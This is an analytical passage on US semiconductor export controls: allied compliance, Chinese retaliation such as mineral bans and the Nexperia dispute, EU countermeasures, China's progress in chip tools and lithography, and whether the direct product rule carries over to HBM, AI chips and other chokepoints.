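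Chinese officials have repeatedly threatened countries that considered joining the American controls, according to Allen and Goldston. These threats raise C, the cost of complying in the inequality, because an ally must add the expected cost of Chinese retaliation to its lost sales. In the example, complying initially cost the ally 80 and refusing cost 90, so it would refuse if expected retaliation added more than 10 to the cost of complying.

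China has responded mainly by using its control over mineral supplies. On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch published their first tool rule, the Chinese government announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences from 1 August. Both metals go into specialised chips, and China produces nearly all of the world's primary gallium. Buyers stocked up in July, when Chinese customs recorded exports of about 5 tonnes of gallium products and more than 8 tonnes of germanium products. Customs recorded no exports of either in August. Shipments resumed once officials began to grant licences.

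China's export rule named no country, much like the Dutch and Japanese rules, but it affected some countries more than others. Japan, Germany and the Netherlands were the largest buyers of Chinese gallium products in 2022. The timing suggests retaliation, though Beijing cited its own national security.

On 3 December 2024, a day after Washington issued two new direct product rules, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States and forbade companies in other countries to pass the materials on to it. Chinese customs had recorded no direct shipments of gallium or germanium to the United States in the first ten months of 2024, so for those two metals the ban mostly made existing practice official. China suspended the ban in November 2025 as part of a trade truce. By then China had also announced its own extraterritorial rule, on foreign goods containing Chinese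 rare earths.

China has threatened Japan over chipmaking tools more than it has acted against it. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Chinese officials had warned of severe economic retaliation if Japan further restricted sales and servicing, and that Toyota feared losing access to minerals. Japan still added to its control list in April 2025 but did not ban servicing, so the warning may have had some effect on the measure where complying with Washington would have hurt Japan most.

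China took a harsher step in January 2026, when it banned exports of dual-use goods to Japanese military users and to anyone helping to strengthen Japan's armed forces. The ban arose from a dispute over Taiwan, after Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that a Chinese attack on the island could threaten Japan's survival. The ban is therefore poor evidence of how China punishes controls on chipmaking tools, but it shows that Beijing will use its export laws against an American ally.

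Nexperia, a chipmaker based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech and makes simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. On 29 September 2025 the US Commerce Department issued its Affiliates Rule, which extended Wingtech's place on the Entity List to Nexperia. The next day the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia under a 1952 emergency law, citing fears that Wingtech would move technology and production to China. Court papers showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to win an exemption. The Dutch minister denied acting under American pressure.

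On 4 October China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which packaged about 70% of the chips the company made in Europe. Carmakers began to run short of chips, and Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico. China started granting exemptions for civilian use in November, and on 19 November the Dutch government suspended its order, seven weeks after issuing it.

The Nexperia dispute showed that China can quickly make a Dutch government retreat when it controls a production step that European industry needs. China has less power over ASML, whose scanners it wants, but it could instead retaliate against any Dutch or European company that depends on Chinese supplies.

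ChinaTalk suggests that China might retaliate less against a law that came from Congress, because the president could say he had no choice. It cites the Jackson–Vanik amendment, which Congress used in 1974 to restrict trade with the Soviet Union, and says the backlash was minimal. But Moscow rejected its trade agreement with the United States within days of the law's signing. The Dutch and Japanese would also still be exposed to retaliation, because their own governments would have to adopt the new controls.

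| Countermeasure | Date | Used or threatened |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese licences for gallium and germanium | From August 2023 | Used |
| Chinese warning to Japan over tool sales and servicing | Reported September 2024 | Threatened |
| Chinese ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | December 2024 | Used, then suspended in November 2025 |
| Chinese block on Nexperia's exports | October 2025 | Used, then eased from November 2025 |
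| Chinese ban on dual-use goods for Japan's military | January 2026 | Used, in a dispute over Taiwan |
| EU blocking statute | In force since 1996 | Used over Cuba and Iran, but not over tool controls |
| EU anti-coercion instrument | In force since December 2023 | Available, but not used over tool controls |

### What the European Union could do

The EU's blocking statute is the closest modern equivalent of the orders France and Britain gave in 1982. The EU adopted it in 1996 in response to American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. It forbids European companies to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex and lets them recover losses those laws cause. The European Commission could add the MATCH Act to the annex, although the European Parliament and member states could object.

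The EU's blocking statute has not protected companies well. In 2018 the EU extended it to cover the American sanctions on Iran that President Trump had restored. The French oil company Total still left a large Iranian gas project that August because it could not risk losing access to American banks. ASML would face a similar choice. An order to keep servicing scanners in China would not give it a substitute for the American light sources and parts it might lose.

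The EU's anti-coercion instrument applies when a foreign government uses or threatens trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state change its policy. The EU can respond with tariffs, limits on services and investment, or exclusion from public contracts. The MATCH Act seems to fit the definition closely, since it would give the Dutch government a deadline to change its rules and penalise Dutch exports if the government refused.

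The procedure is slow, though. The Commission normally has up to four months to examine a case, and the member states then take about eight weeks to decide by qualified majority whether coercion has occurred. Together these steps take roughly 180 days before talks or countermeasures, longer than the 150 days the Senate version of the MATCH Act would give allies. The EU could start earlier, because the instrument also covers threats. The member states that have backed the Dutch objections would also risk their own trade with the United States to defend a Dutch company's sales.

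## Whether tool controls slow Chinese chipmaking or speed up its own toolmakers

Four years after the first American tool controls, Chinese fabs still buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of foreign machines a year, and China's own toolmakers have grown several times over. Supporters and opponents of tighter controls each predicted some of this. Judging which side is right requires knowing which machines the fabs bought, what they made with them, and what they would have done without the controls. Sales figures are fairly good, but production figures are much worse because SMIC and Huawei publish little about their advanced chips.

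### Who still sells tools to China

China imported $47.1 billion of chipmaking tools in 2024, and 30% of them came from Japan, according to TrendForce's *China's 1H25 Chip Equipment Imports From Japan Dip 2.9%* (2025). SEMI, the equipment makers' trade association, put world spending on tools at $135 billion for 2025. Subtracting the other regions' spending leaves about $49 billion, or 36%, for China. A broker's note summarised in Reportify's *China Semicap Imports Tracker* (2025) also puts China's share at 36% for 2024.

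| Origin of shipments to China | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $14.3 billion | $6.4 billion in the first half |
| Singapore | About $4.9 billion | $5.7 billion |
| United States | About $3 billion | About $2 billion |
| Malaysia | Less than $1.7 billion | $3.4 billion |

The figures for Singapore, Malaysia and the United States come from Nikkei Asia's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia amid supply chain shift*, with the 2024 values calculated from its growth rates. Nikkei Asia also reports that China imported more than $42 billion of tools from Japan and $35 billion from the Netherlands over 2020–2025.

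American toolmakers have mostly stayed in the Chinese market, even though their direct shipments from the United States have fallen. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA together earned nearly $19 billion from China in fiscal 2025, and China accounted for more than 30% of each company's sales. They increasingly ship from their factories in Singapore and Malaysia. Tools shipped to China from those two countries and the United States total only $11 billion, even if all of them are counted as American. Some of the remaining revenue probably comes from servicing, which customs data on machines would miss. Anyone who measured backfilling by country of origin would therefore mistake some American sales for foreign ones.

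Company figures better show whether Dutch and Japanese firms took over sales that American firms were barred from making, and they show no continuing surge. China's share of ASML's revenue fell from 36% in 2024 to 29.1% in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers booked record 2025 revenues*. It fell again to about 16% in the first half of 2026. Tokyo Electron earned more than 40% of its revenue in China in fiscal 2025, and its finance chief expected about 35% the following year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped*. Part of the decline reflects growth elsewhere, since spending on tools in Taiwan rose 90% in 2025.

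These totals could still hide backfilling at particular fabs. The House Select Committee found that foreign firms sold much more to restricted Chinese companies as American controls tightened. Backfilling probably did happen, but mainly at those companies, while American firms kept most of their business with other customers.

The evidence of stockpiling is strongest for mid-2023, when Chinese imports rose sharply before the Dutch and Japanese rules took effect. Later surges are harder to interpret, partly because a few scanner deliveries can greatly change a monthly total. Reportify put imports at $7.1 billion in September 2025, up 42% on a year earlier and 68% on the previous month, although neither the Netherlands nor Japan had a major new tool restriction about to start.

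Stockpiling also makes it take longer to tell whether a control works. The restrictions would have little effect until 2026 on a fab that bought three years' worth of machines in 2023, so healthy Chinese output in 2024 and 2025 is weak evidence that the controls failed.

### How immersion machines make chips designed for EUV

The resolution formula in the Japanese and Dutch rules gives 36 nm for ASML's immersion scanners. For EUV machines, which use 13.5 nm light and usually have a lens aperture of 0.33, it gives about 10 nm. An immersion scanner cannot print the densest layers of an advanced chip in one exposure.

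A fab can get around this by splitting the pattern. It prints and etches every other line, coats the wafer again, and prints the remaining lines in the gaps. Using four rounds instead of two packs the lines even closer. Another method needs fewer exposures. The fab prints a line, deposits a film along its sides, and removes the line, leaving two side walls that each become a line. This method relies heavily on deposition and etching tools, which is one reason controls on those tools matter for 7 nm chips too.

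TSMC proved the technique in commercial 7 nm production in 2018, two years before it made 5 nm chips with EUV, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*.

It is expensive, though, because every repetition takes scanner time and gives the fab another chance to misalign the pattern. Suppose a chip has ten dense layers, and each exposure, with the etching that follows, leaves 99% of the chips undamaged. Then

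share of good chips = 0.99ⁿ,

where n is the number of exposures. With EUV, n is 10 and 90% of the chips work. With four immersion exposures per layer, n is 40 and only 67% work. The fab has used four times as many exposures to get fewer chips, or more than five times as many for each chip that works. If each step leaves 98% undamaged, the share of good chips falls to 45% and the ratio rises to about seven. These numbers are invented and real processes are less uniform, but small errors do compound in this way.

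American Affairs, a policy journal, reports that Huawei's designs have pushed SMIC to use ASML's machines beyond their intended capabilities, often with low and inconsistent yields. (Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work.)

### What Chinese fabs were making by late 2026

Huawei sold its first phone with an SMIC 7 nm processor in 2023. Three years later, SMIC's best process was still in the 7 nm class, while TSMC had begun making 2 nm chips in late 2025. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a teardown of Huawei's flagship phone chip, which found that density had improved steadily but the chip was still much less energy efficient than foreign rivals. SMIC has also tried to make 5 nm chips, but apparently without a viable yield, according to the AI Futures Project.

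China's chip production falls short in volume as well as quality. Liang and Li (2026) argue in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that SMIC's limited capacity holds back Chinese AI chips more immediately than any weakness in design. Nikkei Asia reports that SMIC, Hua Hong and fabs linked to Huawei plan aggressive expansion at 7 nm and possibly 5 nm. The controls' practical effect depends on how much of that expansion these companies can equip.

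SMIC's finances don't show whether tool controls slow Chinese chipmaking or speed up China's own toolmakers. The company had record revenue of $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 91% of it from China, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. But SMIC attributed its unexpectedly strong quarter to power chips, specialty memory and controllers, which fabs can generally make on older processes. At that quarter's rate, SMIC's annual revenue would be about $13 billion, roughly a tenth of TSMC's $122 billion in 2025.

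Huawei's Ascend chips are the best-known product of the advanced lines. *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart, 2026) cites a projection that they will have about 60% of China's AI chip market by the end of 2026. The Ascend 910C runs language models at an estimated 60–70% of the speed of Nvidia's H100, announced in 2022. It has about a seventh of the throughput of Nvidia's newer B300 when the B300 uses a low-precision number format. SMIC could also make fewer chips than past Ascend volumes suggest, because some of the processors contained chips from TSMC.

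*China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026) reports that Huawei has since promised its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, for the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of its original target. An earlier launch would show that Huawei's designers are working quickly, but not that SMIC can make the chip in large numbers.

The memory makers have done better. Ma reports that CXMT announced mass production of its fifth-generation memory platform in September 2026. A worldwide memory shortage has prompted expansions at CXMT and YMTC that Nikkei Asia describes as the largest in either company's history. YMTC makes flash memory, which stacks its cells vertically and does not need EUV, so limits on lithography constrain it less than they constrain SMIC.

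The Foundation for American Innovation estimates that America has roughly 75% of the world's AI computing power and China has 15%. It credits export controls for the gap, but controls on finished chips contributed as well as controls on tools, and so did American technology companies' much larger spending.

### Chinese tools in volume use

Chinese toolmakers' sales have grown quickly. Naura's revenue rose from 6 billion yuan in 2020 to 27 billion in the first nine months of 2025, according to Nikkei Asia. Between 2020 and 2025, AMEC's revenue more than quintupled, and that of Piotech, which makes deposition tools, grew thirteenfold. *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (China Daily, 2026) cites a Japanese firm's ranking that placed three Chinese toolmakers among the world's 20 largest in 2025, up from one in 2022. Chinese toolmakers' profit margins have slipped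 because the companies undercut each other on price.

If the controls caused this growth, Chinese toolmakers should have gained the most market share in the restricted types of tool. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, measured their share of world sales for each type of tool from 2019 to 2024.

| Class of tool | Change in Chinese share, 2019–2024 | Chinese share in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
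| Testers for simple chips | +24 points | 69% |
| Dry etching | +9 points | 11% |
| Physical vapour deposition | +9 points | 10% |
| Chemical vapour deposition | +6 points | 7% |
| Atomic layer deposition | No gain | Under 1% |
| Lithography | Negligible | 4% at most |

Chinese firms gained most in testers for simple chips, which the controls on advanced chipmaking barely affect. They gained least in lithography and in atomic layer deposition, which builds films one layer of atoms at a time. Both are among the tools governments have restricted most. Technical difficulty predicts the gains better than the controls do.

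Some of the timing supports ASML's warning. Applied Materials leads the market for polishing tools, which flatten the wafer between steps. The Chinese share of that market rose from 1.5% in 2022 to almost 11% in 2023, just after the American controls began. Piotech also gained nearly all its share in chemical vapour deposition in the last two years of the period. CSET thinks the controls have "almost certainly" contributed to demand for Chinese tools. The controls probably had this effect mainly where Chinese firms already had a machine that was nearly good enough.

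These are shares of the world market, and Chinese toolmakers sell mostly at home. If they sold only in China, and China bought 36% of the world's etchers, as it did of tools in general, an 11% world share would mean they supplied about 31% of Chinese demand. Their world share would also rise whenever China bought more tools, even if no Chinese fab switched supplier. CSET's data do not record where each sale took place, so they cannot be used to separate the effect of fabs switching supplier from that of China buying more tools.

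### Chinese lithography, from prototype to production

In July 2026 a person familiar with the project told Reuters that the state-owned firm Aishengna had begun mass-producing immersion DUV machines. Output would be about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). Aishengna, founded in 2023, has absorbed teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a lithography start-up affiliated with SiCarrier. The Reuters source said the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. Within days, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had delivered the first five.

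Validation is only a trial in a working fab. JPMorgan's analysts pointed out that volume manufacturing depends on yield, alignment, speed and reliability over thousands of wafer runs, which a handful of deliveries cannot establish.

| Chinese machine | Latest reported stage | Used to make chips in volume |
|---|---|---|
| Etching and deposition tools from Naura, AMEC and Piotech | Commercial sales | Yes |
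| SMEE's older lithography machines | Commercial sales | Mainly in packaging |
| Aishengna's immersion DUV machine | First five in fab tests, July 2026 | No report of it |
| EUV prototype in Shenzhen | Produces EUV light, December 2025 | No |

The EUV prototype is much further from use. A team that included former ASML engineers finished it in early 2025, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). It fills almost an entire factory floor and had not produced a working chip when the article was published. The government wants chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. ASML took 18 years to get from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial chips.

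The team depends on parts from older ASML machines and restricted components from Nikon and Canon, and it has struggled to replace Zeiss's optics. A working prototype built this way would not free China from foreign suppliers, because salvaged parts cannot support a production line. The controls also failed to keep second-hand parts from reaching the project.

Other claims deserve less weight. Chinese media reported in March 2025 that Huawei would begin trial production with EUV that year and mass production in 2026, but no primary source confirmed the reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmap examined*. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* warns that posturing and misperception affect how outsiders read such announcements.

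The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tried to estimate when Chinese machines would matter commercially. It took the time ASML and its customers had needed for each stage and added it to the dates when China reached a similar point. For example, it judged Yuliangsheng's 2025 immersion machine comparable to ASML's of about 2007. ASML needed another eight years to sell a scanner capable of 7 nm, and TSMC began commercial 7 nm production three years after that, which gives 2033 to 2036 for China. Counting instead from the start of China's overall lithography effort gives 2032 to 2038. For 5 nm production with EUV, the estimates range from 2037 to 2044.

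The forecast appeared in June, just before the news about Aishengna, but that news does not contradict it. The group already expected 28 nm machines in production around 2027, and its later dates are for 7 nm.

Using ASML's history to forecast China's progress could make the estimate too early or too late. China knows that the machines work and can take examples apart, which ASML could not do. But China's suppliers have less experience, and its fabs lack some of the other advanced tools needed to test a new scanner fully. ASML also developed its machines without help from AI systems, and the forecasters list faster research with AI among their main uncertainties.

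Forecasts on prediction markets and similar sites can look far more optimistic. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 38 people gave an 80% chance of yes to *Will a Chinese firm market an EUV photolithography machine before 2033?* (DerMannOhneEigenschaften, 2023). But a firm can market a machine years before a fab can make chips with it profitably, so both forecasts could be right.

### What statistical studies can and cannot measure

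Economists usually study controls by comparing fields that a policy restricts with fields that it leaves alone:

estimated effect = change in restricted fields − change in unrestricted fields.

If patent applications fell by 5% in restricted fields and rose by 15% elsewhere, the estimated effect would be a loss of 20 percentage points.

*Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) applies this method to patents filed across borders. American applications in China fell by 12–40% relative to unrestricted fields. Chinese applications abroad fell too, which the paper attributes to a shrinking American market that gave Chinese companies less reason to innovate.

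That is some evidence against the idea that restrictions spur Chinese invention, but it is a poor test for toolmakers. A company files patents where it expects to sell, so Naura could invent more than ever for Chinese fabs while filing less abroad. Beijing may also have moved engineers from unrestricted fields into restricted ones, in which case the unrestricted fields no longer show what would have happened without the policy.

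A larger study, *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026), avoids the problem of foreign filings by using 6.7 million Chinese patents filed at home. Only 1% of Chinese patents are also filed in the United States. The study measures how much Chinese inventors draw on American science by matching scientific phrases in the patents to research papers, and it casts doubt on whether cutting off that science would impede them. Cutting off chipmaking tools is different, because anyone can read a paper about EUV optics, but the Shenzhen team still cannot make mirrors like Zeiss's.

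On the suppliers' side, *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites Andreas Schumacher's 2024 CSIS study of thirty firms, which found no negative effect of American chip controls on innovation. It also cites another 2024 CSIS paper, which warns that lost revenue could weaken American companies' research. The two are compatible because toolmakers kept large Chinese sales throughout the period and had not yet lost that revenue. A cutoff as broad as the MATCH Act's would test the warning much more severely.

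None of these studies isolates the effect of tool controls on chip output, and no comparable country went without the controls. Several other things changed in the same years. Huawei lost access to TSMC in 2020 and began to support Chinese toolmakers. The third phase of China's state chip fund is expected to invest more than $47 billion. The AI boom and the memory shortage raised demand for everything a Chinese fab could make. Beijing had made EUV a national goal in 2015, years before China lost access to the machines, so some of the push for Chinese tools would have happened without the controls.

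The most direct evidence of delay comes from three people involved in China's chip effort, who told Reuters that export restrictions had slowed the country's progress for years and constrained Huawei's production of advanced chips. They spoke anonymously, but had no obvious reason to make US policy look effective. SMIC's record fits their account. TSMC moved from 7 nm to 5 nm in two years with EUV, while SMIC, without it, has spent at least three years in the 7 nm class. SMIC might have been slower than TSMC anyway, but EUV machines would very likely have helped.

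### How long scanners run without servicing

A ban on servicing would affect machines that China already owns, but estimates of its effect are very rough. CNAS says only that, according to experts, China would struggle to keep its lithography equipment running without servicing, and it gives no time frame. The one-year figure comes from ChinaTalk, which attributes it to unnamed experts and doubts that Chinese fabs would come to a halt.

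Since October 2022, US persons have needed a licence to service tools in advanced Chinese fabs, yet SMIC has kept making 7 nm chips and improved its process. This evidence from American toolmakers is partial, but it casts doubt on whether etching, deposition and inspection tools would stop working entirely within a year of losing their makers' service. Scanners may be different, because ASML never withdrew its staff and the fabs have fewer substitutes.

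Parts are probably a bigger problem than labour, since many of the field engineers are Chinese. The laser in an immersion scanner wears out, and ChinaTalk names a Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, that might supply a replacement. Unauthorised vendors also sell copies of some components. An industry executive told Nikkei Asia that Chinese fabs already take consumable parts from one machine to repair others.

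Taking some broken machines apart to repair others could keep much more of a fleet running. Suppose that 25% of a fab's 100 scanners fail each year for want of a part that China cannot make, and that each scrapped scanner provides parts for two repairs. In the first year, the fab would scrap about eight of the 25 failed machines and repair the rest. The fleet would shrink by roughly 8% a year instead of 25%, leaving 77 machines after three years instead of 42. This works only if different parts fail in different machines. If every scanner wears out the same laser component, the scrapped ones won't contain a working replacement.

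A scanner can also degrade but keep running. One that no longer aligns patterns accurately enough for 7 nm chips might still work well at 28 nm. The first sign of a successful servicing ban might therefore be falling yields on advanced lines, which SMIC would be unlikely to announce.

### Years of delay against years of acceleration

A rough calculation shows how much faster Chinese toolmakers would have to move for a ban on immersion scanners to backfire. Let b be the number of foreign scanners China would buy each year without a ban, and N the number of years before Chinese firms could build comparable ones in volume. Let d be the number they would then build each year, and A the number of years by which a ban brings that date forward. At the end of the N years, the ban has left China with fewer scanners if

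d × A < b × N.

If the ban starts in 2027 and Chinese scanners capable of 7 nm would otherwise arrive in volume in 2035, the middle of the AI Futures Project's range, N is 8 years. Assuming China would buy 40 foreign scanners a year without the ban and could later build 60 a year itself, the ban backfires only if it brings Chinese scanners forward by more than 5.3 years.

| Years brought forward | Scanners added by 2035 without a ban | Scanners added by 2035 with a ban | China's position under the ban |
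|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 320 | 0 | 8 years of purchases behind |
| 2 | 320 | 120 | 5 years behind |
| 4 | 320 | 240 | 2 years behind |
| 6 | 320 | 360 | 1 year ahead |

The result depends heavily on d, the number of machines Chinese firms could build each year. At 20 a year, which Aishengna reportedly plans for 2027, no acceleration within the eight years would make up for the lost imports. At 120 a year, close to ASML's present rate, bringing the date forward by 2.7 years would be enough.

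China has about 270 ASML scanners that can make 7 nm chips. If ending servicing shrank that fleet by 8% a year, as in the example above, China would lose around 135 machines by 2035, and the break-even point would rise from 5.3 years to 7.6.

The calculation assumes that Chinese scanners would be as good as ASML's, that lithography is the scarcest tool in the fab, and that nobody smuggles machines in. It also stops in 2035, so it leaves out the leverage the allies would lose once China could supply itself.

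Nobody knows how much a full ban would speed up China's own toolmakers. China had an immersion lithography machine in fab tests while its ordinary fabs could still buy the NXT:1980i from ASML, so much of the political effort and money is already in place without a full ban. A ban would still give Chinese lithography firms the captive customers they have lacked. An acceleration of a year or two seems quite plausible. Cutting more than five years from an eight-year wait would require a lack of customers to have been the main obstacle, but the trouble with optics and other components suggests that it was not.

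N is already close to zero for most etching and deposition tools, so a ban would cause little delay. Atomic layer deposition seems more like lithography, where a ban could cause a longer delay.

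## Whether the method carries over to other chokepoints

Immersion scanners are unusually well suited to coercion. They are hard to hide, and nearly all come from one company that needs American parts. The company's home government has a lot to lose from a dispute with the United States, and China will probably take years to match the machines. Few other goods have all these features, but the United States has still applied the direct product rule to several other goods since 2020, and China has written a similar rule.

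### Five conditions drawn from the tool case

A coercive control needs few suppliers, because a determined buyer only has to find one that won't comply. Suppose each of n suppliers complies with probability q, independently of the others. Then

chance that all comply = qⁿ.

If each supplier independently has a 95% chance of complying, the chance that all of them comply is 86% with three suppliers, 60% with ten and almost zero with 200. This calculation exaggerates the risk of failure, because real companies watch one another and a lone holdout may be too small to meet the demand. Still, pressure that works on three companies could easily fail on 200, even if each of the 200 is just as likely to comply.

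The suppliers must also need something American that they cannot soon replace. Otherwise a foreign company has little reason to respect Washington's claim of authority, unless it fears some other punishment.

For the method to work elsewhere, officials must be able to see where shipments go, since a supplier can obey the rule while its customers resell the goods. The suppliers' governments must also depend on Washington enough that they won't order their companies to defy the rule. France and Britain gave such orders in 1982.

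The buyer must also be unable to make the good itself for some years. This determines how long suppliers' compliance remains useful, though it has little to do with whether they comply.

All five conditions hold at least roughly for immersion scanners, so the tool case cannot show which are essential. Cases where one or two are missing are more informative.

### Huawei and TSMC

In May 2020 Commerce barred foreign chipmakers from using American equipment to make Huawei-designed chips without a licence. In August it extended the rule to chips for Huawei that other companies had designed. TSMC, which made Huawei's best processors, stopped taking its orders in May and stopped shipping in mid-September, when the grace period ended. Huawei had provided about 14% of TSMC's revenue in 2019, but TSMC lost little by complying because other customers wanted the capacity, and its revenue grew by about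 25% in 2020.

Huawei's revenue fell from 891 billion yuan in 2020 to 637 billion in 2021, partly because it had sold its budget phone brand, Honor. The rule still allowed some sales under licence. Reuters reported that between November 2020 and April 2021 Commerce approved 113 licences for sales to Huawei, worth $61 billion. By 2024 Huawei's revenue had recovered to 862 billion yuan, and SMIC was making its phone processors.

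TSMC's chips also kept reaching Huawei. In October 2024 TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend AI processors and found a TSMC-made die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese company for which it had produced a matching design. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. CSIS reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies. Each Ascend 910C uses two, so that would be enough for about a million processors. Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

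Four of the conditions held here about as well as they ever do: TSMC was the one main supplier, it could not run its fabs without American equipment, its government depended on Washington for defence, and China could not make chips as good. But although TSMC knew exactly what it was making, it apparently did not know who the chips were for. Commerce responded in January 2025 with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which requires foundries to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless a trusted designer or packaging company attests that it is not.

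A toolmaker is less likely to be fooled in this way, because its own engineers install the machine and can see whose fab it is. But once a scanner is resold, the toolmaker has the same problem as TSMC.

### Russia and the partners that joined in

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Commerce exempted the 27 EU countries, Britain, Canada, Japan, Australia and New Zealand from its new direct product rules for Russia because they were adopting similar controls. It did not exempt South Korea. On 28 February South Korea announced that it would block exports of strategic goods to Russia, and within days Commerce added the country to the exemption list, which eventually grew to 38 partners.

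South Korea's quick change of policy is better evidence that conditional exemptions work than anything in the tool case, where the published exemption set no conditions. But South Korea had little trade to lose, since Russia took less than 2% of its exports in 2021, and much of the world was imposing sanctions that week.

Russia kept importing the goods despite the partners' controls. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that it imported about $8.8 billion of "battlefield goods", such as chips and communications equipment found in its weapons, in the first ten months of 2023. That was only 10% less than before the invasion. Traders in mainland China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates bought much of it and sent it on to Russia.

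A Bank of Finland study found that the prices Chinese exporters charged Russia for controlled goods rose by 87% between 2021 and 2024, while the prices they charged other buyers rose by 9%. A fixed budget therefore bought Russia about 42% less than it would have if its prices had also risen by 9%. The Kyiv estimate is in dollars, so the quantity of goods probably fell by more than 10%.

Ordinary chips leave factories by the billion and pass through several distributors, most of whom never meet the final user. The market for scanners is the opposite, though the market for their spare parts is similar to that for chips. The chips leaked even though nearly all the important supplier governments had joined the controls willingly. This suggests that controls also depend on being able to see where goods end up, and that neither pressure nor consent can replace that visibility.

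### High-bandwidth memory from South Korea

High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips that sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce it, and they expect such concentration to make production easy to monitor. Micron is American, and the other two are South Korean but make their memory with American equipment.

In December 2024 Commerce restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China if its bandwidth exceeded 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of stack area, which every stack then in production did. The direct product rule extended the restriction to the two South Korean firms, and this time Commerce offered South Korea no exemption. The South Korean government did not have to write its own regulation.

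China mattered more to Samsung than to SK Hynix, which sold most of its output to Nvidia. A source told Reuters that Chinese customers provided about 30% of Samsung's revenue from this memory in the first half of 2024. No public case shows either company knowingly breaking the rule since then.

Chinese buyers had plenty of warning because the press reported in the summer of 2024 that controls were coming. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that Huawei had obtained 13 million memory stacks from Samsung, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910C processors. Memory already attached to a processor fell under the limits for that processor instead, so China could still import it inside chips such as Nvidia's H20.

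If forecasts that a memory shortage would cut Ascend production were right, the stockpile only delayed the rule's effect. How long the effect lasts depends on Chinese suppliers. In September 2025 Huawei said its next Ascend chips would use memory it had developed itself, and CXMT has also been working on high-bandwidth memory. Of the goods on which Washington has tried the method, this memory is the most similar to the scanner as a chokepoint, but China is probably closer to making the memory than the scanner.

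### AI chips and the rule for the whole world

Washington can stop Nvidia, an American company, from selling to China without any foreign government's help. It needs the direct product rule to stop foreign foundries from making AI chips for Chinese designers and to control chips that move between other countries.

Commerce set its first limits too loosely in October 2022. Nvidia offered Chinese customers slightly weaker chips, which Commerce later judged to have "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Before Commerce restricted these chips in October 2023, the Chinese company DeepSeek was able to buy the H800s that CSIS says it used to train its R1 reasoning model.

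CNAS estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Even lawful chips are hard to track. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which researchers at Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. The researchers could attribute another 1.1 million only to China in general, and the remaining 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. There are far fewer new immersion scanners, and they are much easier to track.

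The Biden administration tried to prevent resale by controlling exports to nearly every destination. Its AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 let 18 close allies buy almost without restriction, capped the computing power that about 120 other countries could import, and continued to bar sales to China and other arms-embargoed countries. It also extended the direct product rule to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model.

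In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. It objected to the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with dozens of countries placed in a second tier. The rule involved few suppliers, but it required scores of buyers' governments to accept a limit on their own growth, a problem that none of the five conditions covers. A control aimed at one country can work despite offending a few suppliers' governments, but a worldwide quota also offends most of the customers.

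On the day it announced the withdrawal, Commerce warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world risked breaking American export rules, since Huawei had probably obtained them in violation of the direct product rule. It softened the wording after Beijing protested. The rule's logic can thus extend from the factory that makes a chip to a company in a third country that only uses it.

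Some people want to use the same chokepoints to limit AI everywhere. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose export controls, production caps and chip tracking that would let governments halt training runs above a set amount of computing. They do not assume governments have the political will to do this. American coercion might bring foreign suppliers into such a regime, but it could not bind the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power.

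### China's rule on foreign goods with its rare earths

Rare earths are 17 metallic elements used in strong magnets, lasers and polishing powders. China refines more than 90% of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). On 9 October 2025, ten days after Washington issued its Affiliates Rule, China's Ministry of Commerce announced that companies abroad would need its licence to export certain goods containing Chinese rare earths from one foreign country to another.

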